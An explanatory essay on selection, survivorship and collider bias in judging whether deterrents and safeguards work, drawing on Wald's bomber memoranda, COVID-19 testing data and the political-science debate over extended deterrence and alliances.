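# Selection and survivorship bias when estimating deterrent or safety effects from observed outcomes

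## Asking how each case got into the record

Selection bias is error that arises because the cases available for study differ systematically from the cases the question is about. It is a persistent problem in judging whether a deterrent or safeguard works, because both work by preventing events, and people rarely record events that did not happen. A threat that prevents a crisis leaves no crisis for historians to study, and a machine guard that prevents an injury leaves no accident report. Archives and accident files therefore contain mostly cases where something went wrong anyway. An estimate based on those cases can be too low or too high, or have the wrong sign. Students of military deterrence, epidemiologists and accident researchers have all faced this problem, and people who judge the safeguards on AI systems from deployment records now face it too.

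Before any statistics comes a plainer job, which is to find out how each case got into the record.

### Wald's returning airplanes

The best-known example comes from the Second World War, when the mathematician Abraham Wald worked in the Statistical Research Group, a team at Columbia University that did calculations for the American military. In the story that circulates online, officers show Wald where German fire has hit the bombers that came home. Most of the holes are in the fuselage and few are near the engines, so the officers plan to armor the fuselage. Wald tells them to armor the engines instead, because the planes hit there did not come home.

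Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, at first found almost no evidence for the interesting parts of the story. He had only two vague remarks in a memoir by the group's director, W. Allen Wallis, and Wald's own memoranda, which are purely mathematical. He revised this view somewhat in a postscript, after the statistician Stephen Stigler pointed to a later note by Wallis. In the passage, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis* (2020), Wallis recalls that the military leaned toward protecting the parts with the most hits on returning planes, while Wald started from the assumption that hits fall evenly over the whole plane. The core of the story therefore has one witness, writing in 1980 about events of around 1943, and no witness describes the scene with the officers. The picture that usually accompanies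 the story, an airplane outline covered in red dots, was made decades later and doesn't show Wald's data. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traced it to Cameron Moll, a speaker at web conferences, who around 2005 put fictitious dots on an aircraft outline picked more or less at random.

Wald's memoranda were nearly lost. Wallis had kept them in a box since the group closed its office in 1946, and Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA) went through the box and decided that only the memoranda were worth saving. The center printed all eight as Wald's *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980). Some copies had circulated earlier, and according to CNA, analysts had already used the method on data from the Korean and Vietnam Wars.

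What the memoranda do is estimate how dangerous a hit is without looking at a single lost plane. Let $a_i$ be the fraction of all planes sent out that come back with exactly $i$ hits, and let $q_i$ be the chance that a plane survives its $i$-th hit, given that it survived the earlier ones. Wald imagines the enemy firing dummy bullets, which mark a plane but cannot bring it down. Every plane would then return, and some fraction $b_i$ would carry exactly $i$ marks. With real bullets only a share $q_1 q_2 \cdots q_i$ of those planes gets home, so $a_i = b_i \, q_1 q_2 \cdots q_i$. Turn that round to get $b_i$, add up over all planes with at least one hit, and assume that only enemy fire brings planes down:

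$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{a_i}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_i} = 1 - a_0$$

Everything in this equation except the $q$'s can be calculated from the number of planes sent out and the hits on those that returned. If each hit is as dangerous as the last, the only unknown is $q$, and the equation has one solution. In one of Wald's made-up missions, 400 planes leave and 359 return: 240 untouched, 68 with one hit, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. The solution is $q = 0.85$. If hits weaken a plane, the equation has many solutions, so Wald calculates bounds instead. In another example, where each survived hit cuts the chance of surviving the next by 10 to 20 percent, the chance of surviving one hit is between 0.84 and 0.97.

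The fifth memorandum is the one closest to the legend. It splits the plane into parts. Write $\gamma(i)$ for the share of all hits that land on part $i$ and $\delta(i)$ for the share of the holes on returning planes that are in part $i$. The chance of surviving a hit there is

$$q(i) = \frac{\delta(i)}{\gamma(i)} \, q$$

For the same 400 planes, with each part taking hits in proportion to its exposed area, the results are these.

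| Part | Share of area | Share of holes on returning planes | Chance of surviving one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% | 61% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 95% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 85% |
| Everything else | 23% | 27% | 98% |

The fuselage has 78 holes and the engines have 39, but a hit to the fuselage brings the plane down 5 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for a hit to the engines. Wald barely told the military what to do about this. His last memorandum closes by remarking that such results can guide the placing of armor, though Casselman writes that Wald never gave any such advice.

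The formula needs $\gamma(i)$, which Wald showed cannot be determined from returning planes alone. If every hole on those planes is in one area, the enemy may never hit the other area, or every hit there may be fatal. Both explanations predict the same data, so we need other information to distinguish them. Wald therefore used outside evidence, such as how the enemy's guns scatter their fire, or a trial with dummy bullets. Where that was missing, Wald calculated a lower bound on the chance of surviving a hit to a given part by attributing every loss to that part, treating the others as invulnerable, and solving the equation again.

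A larger sample does not make up for missing cases. Wald covers sampling error in a separate memorandum, where an example with 500 planes gives 95 percent confidence limits of 0.80 and 0.91 for the probability of surviving a hit. Data from more missions would narrow that interval but still would not show where the lost planes were hit.

### Three factors behind every count

Wald's problem is survivorship bias, which is selection bias in which an observer can see only the cases that came through some danger or filter. Other records have other filters, and two more terms cover them all. Exposure is the number of occasions on which the harm or the challenge could have occurred: miles driven, say, or conversations with a chatbot, or country-pair years, where each pair of countries counts once for every year. Recording probability is the chance that an event which happened ends up in the data.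 Then

**recorded events = exposure × harm rate × recording probability**

where the harm rate is the number of harmful events per occasion. As long as the record contains no false entries this is true by definition, and it is useful in the way that bookkeeping is useful. Anyone who explains why a count moved has to name the factor that moved.

Suppose a factory press makes 2 million strokes a year and injures a hand once every 20,000 strokes, or 100 times a year. If workers report two in five of these injuries, the safety office has 40 on file. The factory then fits a guard, and the next year's file has 20. The guard may have halved the injury rate. Or it may jam so often that the factory has moved half the work to another machine, which halves the number of strokes but leaves the risk per stroke unchanged. Or managers may have announced, when the guard was fitted, that anyone who got hurt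 must have removed it, and half the workers who used to report injuries now keep quiet. The file would show 20 injuries in all three cases. The count can also hide a real improvement. A guard with a sensor that logs every contact might halve the injuries but double the share that gets recorded, and the count would stay at 40.

Written as ratios of the year after ($1$) to the year before ($0$), with $E$ for exposure, $h$ for the harm rate and $r$ for the recording probability:

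$$\frac{\text{count}_1}{\text{count}_0} = \frac{E_1}{E_0} \times \frac{h_1}{h_0} \times \frac{r_1}{r_0}$$

Only the ratio of the $h$'s measures safety per occasion. The usual correction, and often the only one, is to divide each count by exposure. This removes the ratio of the $E$'s but leaves the ratio of the $r$'s unchanged. Whether a fall in exposure should itself count as a success depends on the question. For the factory it probably should not, because workers also put their hands in the other machine. It may count as one when a threat persuades a rival to stay out of disputes altogether, since that may be the threat's purpose.

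Wald's planes fit the same scheme if the event is a hit and the record is the set of holes found in the planes that returned. Unusually, the probability that a hit is recorded is one minus the probability that the plane is lost, so more lethal hits are less likely to be recorded.

### Drawing the chain

The first step in making an estimate is therefore to write down five things: the unit (what one row of the data represents), the exposure, the intervention, the outcome, and the comparison (what the intervention is measured against). Suppose the question is how armor around the engines would affect losses among Wald's bombers. The unit is one plane on one mission, the exposure is the hits it takes, the intervention is the armor, the outcome is whether the plane is lost, and the comparison is the same mission without the armor.

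The analyst next lists the steps from exposure to record. A plane flies, a gunner hits it somewhere, it stays in the air or falls, and if it reaches the airfield, the ground crew count the holes and a clerk writes the number down. The analyst then marks every step that the intervention can influence. The armor plate influences whether the plane stays in the air, which is its purpose. It may also influence how often gunners hit the plane, because armor is heavy and a slower plane is an easier target. By bringing planes home, it also changes which holes the ground crew can count.

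This last effect is large. Suppose the plate raised the chance of surviving an engine hit from 61 to 95 percent and changed nothing else. More planes hit in the engines would return, so the number of engine holes on returning planes would rise by more than half. By Wald's formula, the engines' share of all holes on those planes would rise from 19 to about 27 percent. An officer who looked only at the holes would wrongly conclude that the engines had been taking more fire since the armor was added.

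The comparison needs the most care when the intervention affects who is in the data. Mathur and Shpitser (2024), in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, describe a company that gives its staff more control over their work, hoping to cut sick days, and then studies its current employees. The scheme may also persuade some people to stay who would otherwise have left, including some who are chronically ill. In an invented example, nine healthy workers each take 4 sick days a year without the scheme, and a tenth, who is chronically ill and would have taken 20, quits. The average among current staff is 4. With the scheme, the nine healthy workers take 3 days each, and the tenth stays and takes 14. The average rises to 4.1, even though the scheme reduces the number of days each person is off sick.

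Mathur and Shpitser call the gap between two such averages the net treatment difference. They point out that it is not in general a causal effect, since it compares different sets of people. They distinguish it from the average effect on everyone who ever worked for the company and from the average effect on current employees. A company might reasonably want to know any of these, but a study of current employees does not automatically estimate the one it wants. They note that earlier discussions have often not specified which set of employees was meant.

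### Colliders, and why they are not confounders

The diagram "safeguard → record ← severity" shows how false patterns can arise. The arrows are there because the safeguard affects what people report, and because people report bad events more often than trivial ones. No arrow joins safeguard and severity, which are unrelated among all events. Among recorded events they generally are related, because the record is a collider, a variable influenced by two others, and looking only at cases with one value of a collider creates a false link between its two causes. For example, if mild events enter the record only when a safeguard's sensor catches them, the safeguard will appear to make events milder.

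Researchers condition on an outcome when they analyze only the cases in which some result occurred, such as a crisis, a death or a report, and that result has more than one cause. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with the same structure as the diagram. In a simplified version, Britain early in the pandemic tested only frontline health workers, whatever their symptoms, and members of the public ill enough to need a hospital. Among the people tested, health workers would have milder disease than the public, even if health workers, who are exposed to more virus, were on average sicker than everyone else.

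The distortion can be large enough to reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Griffith and colleagues discuss data from a British symptom-tracking app in which people on ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, were twice as likely as others to report a COVID-19 infection judged by symptoms. In an earlier, smaller batch of the data, the odds ratio was above four. Among users who had taken a test, however, the drug appeared mildly protective. The researchers also checked how much non-random sampling would produce the association, and found that sampling alone could explain it.

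Griffith and colleagues note, however, that a collider can create a negative false link, a positive one or none, depending on how the two influences combine, and that it creates none when they exactly multiply. For example, a safeguard that halves the recording probability for mild and severe events alike will distort the count but not the proportions of mild and severe events in the record. If the safeguard changes reporting more for one kind of event than for the other, it will distort the proportions too.

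Writers disagree about how much selection bias is collider bias. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) argues that a range of examples from epidemiology all share one structure, in which the analyst conditions on a common effect of two variables. *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026) also counts survivorship bias as collider bias but argues that not all selection bias is. A trial of a machine guard that enrolled only veteran operators could estimate the effect on veterans correctly and still be wrong about beginners, with no collider involved. The definition at the start of this section covers selection bias with or without a collider. *A novel framework for classification of selection processes in epidemiological research* distinguishes selection that takes place in the population from selection into a study, and says that the usual definitions mostly overlook the former.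 Wald's missing planes are an example of selection in the population, since they were lost over enemy territory before any statistician could draw a sample.

Confounding is a different problem, in which a third factor influences both the safeguard and the outcome. If a factory fits guards to its most dangerous presses first, the guarded presses may injure more people than the unguarded ones because they were more dangerous to begin with. The analyst can correct for this by comparing presses that were equally dangerous before the guards were fitted. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that failing to condition on a confounder can cause bias, and so can conditioning on a collider. Adjusting for every variable in the file can therefore introduce bias. Assigning the guards at random would prevent confounding, but if the guards discouraged reporting, the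 injury file would be as misleading as before.

Much of the bias in estimates of how well deterrents and safeguards work comes from four ways that cases get into the record. Adjusting for confounders does not by itself remove the bias from any of them. The directions of error given below are the usual ones, but the steps by which cases entered a particular dataset can reverse them.

| What gets into the record | Usual direction of error |
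|---|---|
| Only challenges, as in crisis data | Deterrence looks too weak, because the challengers it kept quiet are missing |
| Only severe outcomes, as in fatal-crash data | The safeguard looks too weak, because the people it saved drop out |
| Only reported events | The safeguard looks too weak if it increases reporting, too strong if it discourages it |
| Only survivors, as in many clean records | The danger looks too small, so existing protection gets too much credit |

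## Judging deterrence from crises that happened

Military deterrence is an attempt to prevent an attack by convincing the potential attacker that the costs would exceed the gains. Around 1990, two pairs of political scientists disagreed about how often it works. Huth and Russett, in *Testing Deterrence Theory* (1990), defended their earlier count of 34 successes for deterrent threats in 58 crises, or almost 60 percent. Lebow and Stein, in *Deterrence* (1990), reviewed much the same history, accepted about ten crises as real tests of deterrence, and found at most two successes. The two pairs agreed on what success meant. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, argues that the gap between their counts comes from the way states get into crises.

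### Fifty-eight crises or ten

General deterrence keeps a potential challenger from making any challenge. Immediate deterrence starts after general deterrence has failed and the challenger has made a threat. A defender then tries to get the challenger to back down before it attacks. Both pairs of researchers studied "extended" immediate deterrence, in which the defender protects a third country, called the protégé, rather than its own territory. In 1961, for example, Iraq threatened Kuwait, which had just negotiated its independence from Britain. Britain answered with a threat of its own, and Iraq did not attack.

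Huth and Russett listed crises in which a challenger had made a visible threat and a defender had replied with a visible counterthreat. They scored deterrence as a failure if the challenger then attacked or extracted substantial concessions by threatening force, and as a success otherwise. Kuwait is one of their 34 successes. Lebow and Stein rejected the case because they thought the Iraqi premier, Qasim, had probably been bluffing, in which case there was no planned attack to deter.

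Most of the disagreement was of this sort. Huth and Russett inferred intent from behavior. At a minimum, they required that at least one leader who shaped the challenger's foreign policy was recommending or considering force, and that the state's actions or official statements showed this. They deliberately did not grade how serious the challenger was. They said that doing so properly would require rules drawn up without regard to how each crisis ended, which Lebow and Stein had not supplied.

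Lebow and Stein replied that governments move troops for many reasons, so troop movements cannot establish intent. They wanted documents and other historical evidence, read in context, showing that the challenger seriously meant to attack and the defender seriously meant to resist. When they rejected a case, it was usually because they found no such evidence for one side or the other.

The Soviet pressure on Turkey in 1946 shows how far apart these standards are. Huth and Russett used British intelligence reports from the Foreign Office archives to establish that Soviet forces had moved that March, and they judged the movements and accompanying threats consistent with a possible intention to use force. They considered Turkish and American officials' beliefs about Soviet intentions irrelevant. Lebow and Stein cited historians who mention no impending attack, describe the pressure as purely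 diplomatic, and give evidence that the Turks saw it the same way. Because the United States had backed Turkey and no attack came, the case is a deterrence success on Huth and Russett's reading, but on Lebow and Stein's it doesn't test deterrence.

Researchers also disagreed about which state to label the attacker and which the defender. Huth and Russett explained that by "attacker" they meant only the state that made the first military move or verbal threat, and granted that "initiator" might have been a better word. But which state moved first depends on when the crisis is taken to have begun. Lebow and Stein pointed out that Americans saw the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 as a challenge, while the Soviets had placed them there partly to deter an American invasion. *Dancing in the Dark* (2023), a report from the Dutch research institute HCSS, still lists confusion between defender and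 challenger among the common faults of deterrence assessments, along with indicators that do not measure what they are supposed to.

In their review, Lebow and Stein accepted two cases as successes, an American threat that stopped Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964 and an Egyptian attempt to deter Israel from attacking Syria in 1967. Huth and Russett replied that the Egyptian success lasted one week and that the American case was not military deterrence, because the threat was to suspend economic aid. Fearon remarks that if Lebow and Stein were right, they had helped discover one of the strongest regularities in international politics, comparable to the rule that democracies almost never fight each other.

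Both standards of evidence can bias the count. Under a loose standard, historians include bluffs and count each one that comes to nothing as a success for the defender. Less obviously, under a strict standard they will miss cases where the defender's early warnings worked. Fearon argues that a rational challenger should not consider attacking until it has learned that threats are unlikely to get it what it wants. A challenger that gives up before then never draws up war plans, so a historian who requires war plans as evidence will find them mostly in cases where the early warnings had already failed.

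In a related complaint, Huth and Russett wrote that looking only at serious attackers suited Lebow and Stein's interest in how strongly motivated leaders misjudge risk, but was the wrong way to choose cases for testing when deterrence succeeds. They also objected to requiring that the defender demonstrate resolve, because resolve is supposed to help deterrence succeed and so should not be part of the test for whether anyone attempted it.

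A further problem, which better archives would not solve, is how to classify a crisis in which the defenders both threaten and concede, as Britain and France did in the Munich crisis of 1938. Hitler wanted to attack Czechoslovakia, and the prospect of war with Britain and France helped to dissuade him, but they also gave him the Sudetenland, the part of the country he was demanding. Huth and Russett classified the case as a failure of deterrence, as did Lebow and Stein after first calling it a partial success. Fearon reads it as a case in which threats and concessions together prevented the attack. States in a crisis bargain over many possible settlements, so a threat may work by reducing the concessions, even where no attack was imminent. The definition both pairs shared does not settle how much smaller the concessions must be to count as a success.

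### How states select themselves into crises

Fearon treats a crisis as a sequence of four choices. The challenger first decides whether to threaten. If it does, the defender decides whether to resist, for instance by mobilizing troops. If the defender resists, the challenger decides whether to carry out its threat, and if it does, the defender decides whether to fight. General deterrence succeeds if the challenger makes no threat, and immediate deterrence succeeds if the challenger backs down after the defender resists.

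A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down suffers politically at home. Fearon calls this an audience cost. The audience may be a whole electorate or a few men in a politburo. Audience costs make threats informative because a state that is unlikely to fight is more likely to incur them.

A stripped-down calculation shows who will take the risk. Let $p$ be the challenger's belief, before any crisis, that the defender will resist. Let $a$ be what the challenger gains if the defender gives way, and $r$ the audience cost of backing down. An opportunist, meaning a challenger that will back down if it meets resistance, gains from threatening only if

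$$(1-p)\,a - p\,r > 0, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p < \frac{a}{a+r}$$

A motivated challenger would fight instead. Suppose it expects a war to leave it worse off by $c$, which is less than $r$. It gains from threatening whenever $p < a/(a+c)$, a higher limit than the opportunist's. With $a = 10$, $r = 5$ and $c = 1$, the opportunist threatens if it thinks the chance of resistance is below 67 percent, and the motivated challenger if it thinks the chance is below 91 percent. Both will threaten if they believe the chance is 50 percent, but only the motivated challenger will if an alliance raises that belief to 80 percent.

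In the full model of Fearon (1994), *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, the defender also chooses strategically, and neither side knows how much the other is willing to suffer. Fearon assumes that the defender's value for war is equally likely to fall anywhere between $-k$ and $0$. The defender prefers war to conceding if that value is above $-a_D$, where $a_D$ is what it would lose by conceding. Before the crisis, the challenger therefore puts the probability that the defender prefers war at $a_D/k$. As this probability rises, challenges become rarer, but the chance that a challenger attacks after it has threatened and met resistance rises or stays the same.

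The defender's bluffing also depends on which kind of challenger it probably faces. If the challenger is probably an opportunist, even a defender that is unwilling to fight may mobilize in the hope that a show of force will be enough, so the challenger has reason to doubt the mobilization. Bluffing is less likely to work against a challenger that is probably motivated, so a defender that mobilizes in that case is usually willing to fight. The most believable counterthreats thus occur in the crises with the most determined challengers. Fearon argues that the extra credibility does not make up for the extra determination, because the challenger expected resistance before it made its threat and learns nothing new when it meets it.

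Fearon therefore predicts, contrary to the common view, that immediate deterrence should fail more often in crises where there were visible signs beforehand that the defender was willing to fight, such as an alliance with the protégé. Those same signs should make challenges rarer in the first place. Signs that the defender is unwilling to fight should go with more challenges, but also with more success in turning them back.

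A correlation between credible threats and failed deterrence across crises does not mean that credible threats are ineffective. In any single crisis, all else equal, a more credible threat should make the challenger more likely to back down. Credibility correlates with failure across crises only because it also correlates with the challenger's motivation. In the previous section's terms, a crisis is a collider, and the alliance and the challenger's motivation are two of its causes.

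Fearon's argument also explains the two counts. Lebow and Stein kept the crises in which both sides' threats were believable signs of what they meant to do. If Fearon is right, those crises had motivated challengers, against whom counterthreats seldom work, so a success rate of 2 in 10 is about what we would expect.

### A guarantee that prevents attacks and appears to cause them

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. In each of 1,000 situations, one state might challenge another. In 100 of them, the potential challenger is motivated and attacks in 80 percent of the crises it enters. In 300, it is an opportunist and attacks in 20 percent of its crises, because even opportunists sometimes get drawn into a fight. In the other 600, nobody is interested in a challenge. A powerful state then publicly guarantees the defense of every threatened country. The guarantee deters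 all the opportunists but has no effect on the motivated challengers.

| | Without the guarantee | With the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Crises with motivated challengers | 100 | 100 |
| Crises with opportunists | 300 | 0 |
| Attacks | 80 + 60 = 140 | 80 |
| Share of crises that end in attack | 35% | 80% |
| Share of all situations that end in attack | 14% | 8% |

The guarantee prevents 60 attacks out of 140. A researcher who has only a list of crises will find that deterrence failed in 80 percent of those with a guarantee and 35 percent of those without one, and may well conclude that guarantees provoke aggression. The number of attacks is a product:

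**attacks = situations × share that become crises × share of crises that end in attack**

The total is 1,000 × 0.40 × 0.35 = 140 without the guarantee and 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 80 with it. The guarantee works by lowering the share of situations that become crises from 40% to 10%, which a list of crises cannot show.

The guarantee could prevent even more attacks and still look harmful. If it also cut the motivated challengers' attack rate from 80 to 40 percent, attacks would fall from 140 to 40, but a larger share of crises would still end in attack with the guarantee than without it.

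The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. A guarantee that deterred nobody from starting a crisis and angered every challenger could also produce crises that end in attack 80 percent of the time, but there would be 400 crises and 320 attacks. The failure rate among crises is the same whether the guarantee prevented 60 attacks or caused 180. To tell these two cases apart, a researcher has to know how many situations could have become crises but did not.

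In the same example, a strict test of intent can lower the measured success rate of immediate deterrence. Suppose a historian takes the 400 crises without a guarantee and keeps only those with proof of serious intent, and that this proof exists for exactly the 100 motivated challengers. The success rate falls from 65 percent to 20 percent only because the historian has dropped the other 300 crises.

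Whether the crisis record is biased depends on the question. Past crises are the right cases to study for a government deciding whether to mobilize after receiving a threat, but a government deciding whether to offer a guarantee in peacetime needs to consider all 1,000 situations. For this reason, Fearon objects to treating immediate deterrence as a biased sample of "deterrence in general". He regards the decisions to threaten and to attack as two points in one sequence, and wants researchers to test directly how the first affects the second.

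Surveys of convicted offenders raise the same difficulty. Zimring (1971), in *Perspectives on Deterrence*, defines the deterrent effect of a threat as the number of forbidden acts it prevents, but these surveys leave out the people who refrained from those acts. Anderson (2002), in *The Deterrence Hypothesis and Picking Pockets at the Pickpocket's Hanging*, reports that 76 percent of active criminals either saw no risk of being caught or did not know the likely punishment. That is a good reason to doubt that harsher sentences would deter those criminals, but it is weak evidence about the penalty's whole effect, since the penalty had already failed to deter them. If the penalty deterred 900 of 1,000 tempted people, a survey of the other 100 could still find that none of them had considered it.

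### July 1914 and Venezuela

Fearon looks for signs of this self-selection in the crisis of July 1914, when Austria-Hungary, with German backing, threatened Serbia. The two governments were almost certain that Serbia would fight, thought Russia might, and considered British intervention least likely. By Fearon's reasoning, Britain's warnings should have had the most effect even though they were the least believable, while Serbia's resistance should have been the most believable and had the least effect.

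Events fit this fairly well. Serbia mobilized almost at once, but this made no difference because Vienna had expected it. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, told his assistant early in July that a war confined to Serbia and a continental war against Russia and France were about equally likely. By July 30, Russia's partial mobilization had left Berlin with little doubt that Russia would fight, and Germany went ahead. Berlin never fully believed the British warnings, but soon after the British foreign secretary, Grey, sent a fairly clear one on July 29, Bethmann cabled Vienna twice to urge restraint. By then the Austrians were too committed to turn back.

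Fearon compares the Russian case with a simpler one, in which Germany used gunboats in 1902–03 to make Venezuela pay its debts. Germany had asked Washington beforehand, and the American secretary of state had said that the United States would not oppose force as long as nobody took territory. The Americans then massed a large fleet in the Caribbean, President Theodore Roosevelt issued veiled warnings, and Germany agreed to arbitration. Few people think Roosevelt was likely to go to war with Germany over Venezuelan debts. His weakly credible threat worked on a challenger that had expected no resistance and cared little about the issue, whereas Russia's highly credible threat failed against a challenger that had accepted the risk of war from the start.

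Fearon calls the evidence from July 1914 supportive but not decisive. Part of it rests on what an earlier British warning would have done, which nobody can observe. Historians also disagree about why Bethmann wavered. Marc Trachtenberg credits the news of Russia's partial mobilization more than the British position, and if he is right, Bethmann was moved by the threat that should have had less effect. Germany's quarrels with Venezuela and with Russia also differed in many ways besides the challenger's expectations.

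Lebow and Stein explain failed threats differently, but their account predicts much the same pattern. They argue that leaders with a strong motive to challenge become prone to psychological biases, which lead them to ignore the defender's counterthreats or react violently to them. On this view, strongly motivated challengers are hard to deter because they cannot see the danger, whereas in Fearon's account they knowingly accept it. Evidence of what leaders believed before they made their threats might decide between the two accounts, but a list of outcomes cannot. Bethmann put the odds of war with Russia at even, which favors Fearon's account. German leaders' hopes for British neutrality, which lasted until Britain declared war on August 4, look more like wishful thinking. Fearon argues, however, that it was reasonable to discount Grey's signals, because Britain had an incentive to bluff and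 was preoccupied with Ireland.

The size of the bias also depends on how many challengers misjudge their situation, because a guarantee only keeps challengers out of a crisis if they notice it. Suppose that half the opportunists in the guarantee example overlook the guarantee. There are now 250 crises and 110 attacks, so 44 percent of crises end in attack, much closer to the 35 percent without a guarantee. If those 150 opportunists discover their mistake during the crisis and all back down, only 80 of the 250 crises end in attack, or 32 percent, and the guarantee looks slightly useful. The bias is therefore largest when challengers are well informed, and correcting for it requires finding out what they knew.

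### Testing the prediction on the same 58 crises

Fearon tested his theory in 1994 on Huth and Russett's data, using four signs of the defender's interest in the protégé that a challenger could see before a crisis: an alliance between the two, their geographical closeness, the protégé's share of the defender's trade, and the defender's share of the arms delivered to the protégé.

A good measure of interest should predict whether the defender fights. Fearon first checked this in the 24 crises where deterrence had failed and the defender had to choose between fighting and backing down. He then tested how each measure was related to the success of immediate deterrence in all 58 crises. Under his theory, a measure positively related to fighting should be negatively related to success. He also estimated a logistic regression, a model of the odds of success, with all four measures and five control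 variables.

| Measure of the defender's interest | Correlation with fighting (24 crises) | Correlation with success (58 crises) | Coefficient for success in the full model (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | 0.17 | −0.12 | −7.27 (3.33) |
| Closeness | 0.44 | −0.17 | −2.11 (1.75) |
| Trade | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.98 (0.45) |
| Arms deliveries | −0.20 | 0.14 | 0.41 (0.19) |

Three of the four signs reverse. Allied and neighboring defenders were more likely to fight, but their threats were less likely to succeed. Defenders that had supplied the protégé with many arms were less likely to fight for it, but their threats were more likely to succeed. Fearon suggests that arms deliveries may sometimes be an easy substitute for a real commitment.

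Trade does not fit this pattern, because it predicts both that the defender will fight and, in the full model, that the defender's threats will succeed. Fearon suggests that, if this result is not an accident, challengers systematically overlook what they could learn from trade ties. He adds that he would be surprised if such crude measures could detect that mistake.

The numbers are weak support for such a striking prediction. With 58 cases, a correlation must be at least about 0.26 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and none of the four in the middle column comes close. Three of the four coefficients in the full model are significant, including the one for alliances. But taken literally, the alliance coefficient means that an alliance divides the odds of success by more than 1,400, which suggests that the model has too many variables for so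 few cases. The check on fighting has its own selection problem, because researchers can observe whether a defender fights only in cases where the challenger attacked.

The predicted reversal does not extend to military strength. Like the conventional theory, Fearon's predicts that stronger defenders will succeed more often in crises, but for a different reason. A state that faces a much stronger defender will avoid that defender's vital interests and probe on issues the defender may not care about, where a firm response is often enough to make the challenger back down. The data fit this prediction. When a minor power challenged a major power's protégé, deterrence worked in 18 of 20 crises, compared with fewer than half of the others. Since 1945 it had worked in 12 of 15 crises when the defender had nuclear weapons and in 2 of 9 when it did not. Fearon doubts that fear of nuclear attack explains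 this, because he finds at most two cases in which a nuclear threat could have persuaded the challenger. He points instead to the location of the challenges, since the defender shared a border with the protégé in only 1 of the 15 nuclear cases, compared with 5 of the 9 others.

A critic could reasonably complain that a theory like this can explain away any result. If threats by allies fail, that shows how well the alliance had screened out opportunists. If threats by strong states succeed, that is also selection, and if the trade result doesn't fit, challengers must have made a mistake. Fearon answers this, at least for measures of interest, by writing that anyone who uses the argument to explain why alliances go with failure must also apply it to trade and closeness. The trade result therefore counts against his theory.

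The complaint applies more strongly to people who use the argument to defend a particular policy. Because of selection, a guarantee that prevents many challenges might still show a high failure rate in crises, but a guarantee that prevents none might show one too. A high failure rate is therefore poor evidence against the guarantee, but it isn't evidence in its favor either. Defending the policy still requires evidence that challenges became rarer.

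In *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, Signorino and Tarar (2006) reanalyzed the crises Huth had compiled, using a statistical model in which the challenger decides whether to attack by estimating whether the defender will fight. They again found that alliances were associated with deterrence failure, and thought selection might be the reason. Most of their other results were in the intuitively expected direction, so selection may have shrunk many of the estimates but reversed very few. Because they reused the same data, their analysis is more a check on Fearon's statistics than a new test of his theory.

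Danilovic (2001), in *Conceptual and Selection Bias Issues in Deterrence*, tightened the criteria for an immediate deterrent threat, compiled a new set of crises from 1895 to 1985, and added compromise as an outcome between success and failure. She framed her hypotheses to account for the beliefs states hold before a crisis, which no data set records. More powerful states were less likely to give in, as she expected if there was a selection effect, and alliances predicted behavior more reliably than earlier research had assumed. Only compromise was strongly linked to the balance of power. A researcher who allows only success and failure must code compromises such as Munich as one or the other, so earlier findings about military strength may depend partly on that choice.

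Danilovic's crises also begin after someone has made a threat, so they cannot show whether alliances make threats rarer. That is the half of Fearon's prediction that matters most to a government considering a guarantee. Testing it requires data on rivals during the years when neither challenged the other. Huth and Russett (1993), in *General Deterrence between Enduring Rivals*, noted that hardly anyone had compared such cases systematically.

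## Adding the challenges that never came

The direct way to study years without a challenge is to include them in the data. A researcher lists every pair of states in every year, not just the crises, and records whether either state challenged the other. Political scientists call each row a dyad-year, or a directed dyad-year if it specifies which state would be the challenger and which the target. With 190 states, one year has 35,910 directed dyad-years, almost all of them peaceful.

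### Every pair of states in every year

The usual reference for this design is an article by the political scientist Ashley Leeds, *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003). Leeds found that states were less likely to start a militarized dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of force, against a target that had an ally pledged to defend it. Leeds and Jesse Johnson later analyzed defense agreements worldwide from 1816 to 2001. *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011) reports their finding that countries with defense pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others.

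Johnson, Leeds and Wu then compared pacts with one another. Rice University's *Allies' military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) reports that both factors mattered for deterrence. Challengers were 25 percent less likely to start a dispute when the target's allies were strong, but the chance of a dispute was already very small. If that chance is 4 in 1,000 in an ordinary year, a 25 percent cut makes it 3 in 1,000.

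Adding these rows creates a new problem, because most of them have nothing to do with deterrence. Bolivia, for example, would not attack Botswana even if no threat deterred it. Such rows are harmless if pacts are equally common among pairs with and without a quarrel, but governments look for allies when they have something to fear. In the invented example below, a pact halves the risk of attack wherever there is a quarrel.

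| | With a pact | Without a pact |
|---|---|---|
| Pair-years with a quarrel | 30 attacks in 600 (5%) | 40 attacks in 400 (10%) |
| Pair-years with no quarrel | 0 attacks in 900 | 0 attacks in 8,100 |
| All pair-years | 30 attacks in 1,500 (2.0%) | 40 attacks in 8,500 (0.5%) |

Over all pairs, states with pacts are attacked four times as often as states without them. If pacts were mostly between states in quiet regions, the error would go the other way, and a useless pact would look protective. In either case, widening the sample removes the selection bias but introduces confounding, because a quarrel affects both whether a state has a pact and whether it is attacked.

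Many researchers keep only "politically relevant" pairs of states, usually neighbors and pairs that include a major power. This excludes pairs like Bolivia and Botswana, but it only roughly identifies which states have a quarrel. A tighter filter, such as keeping only pairs with a recent dispute, brings back the selection bias because it excludes any pair that a security guarantee has kept quiet for decades.

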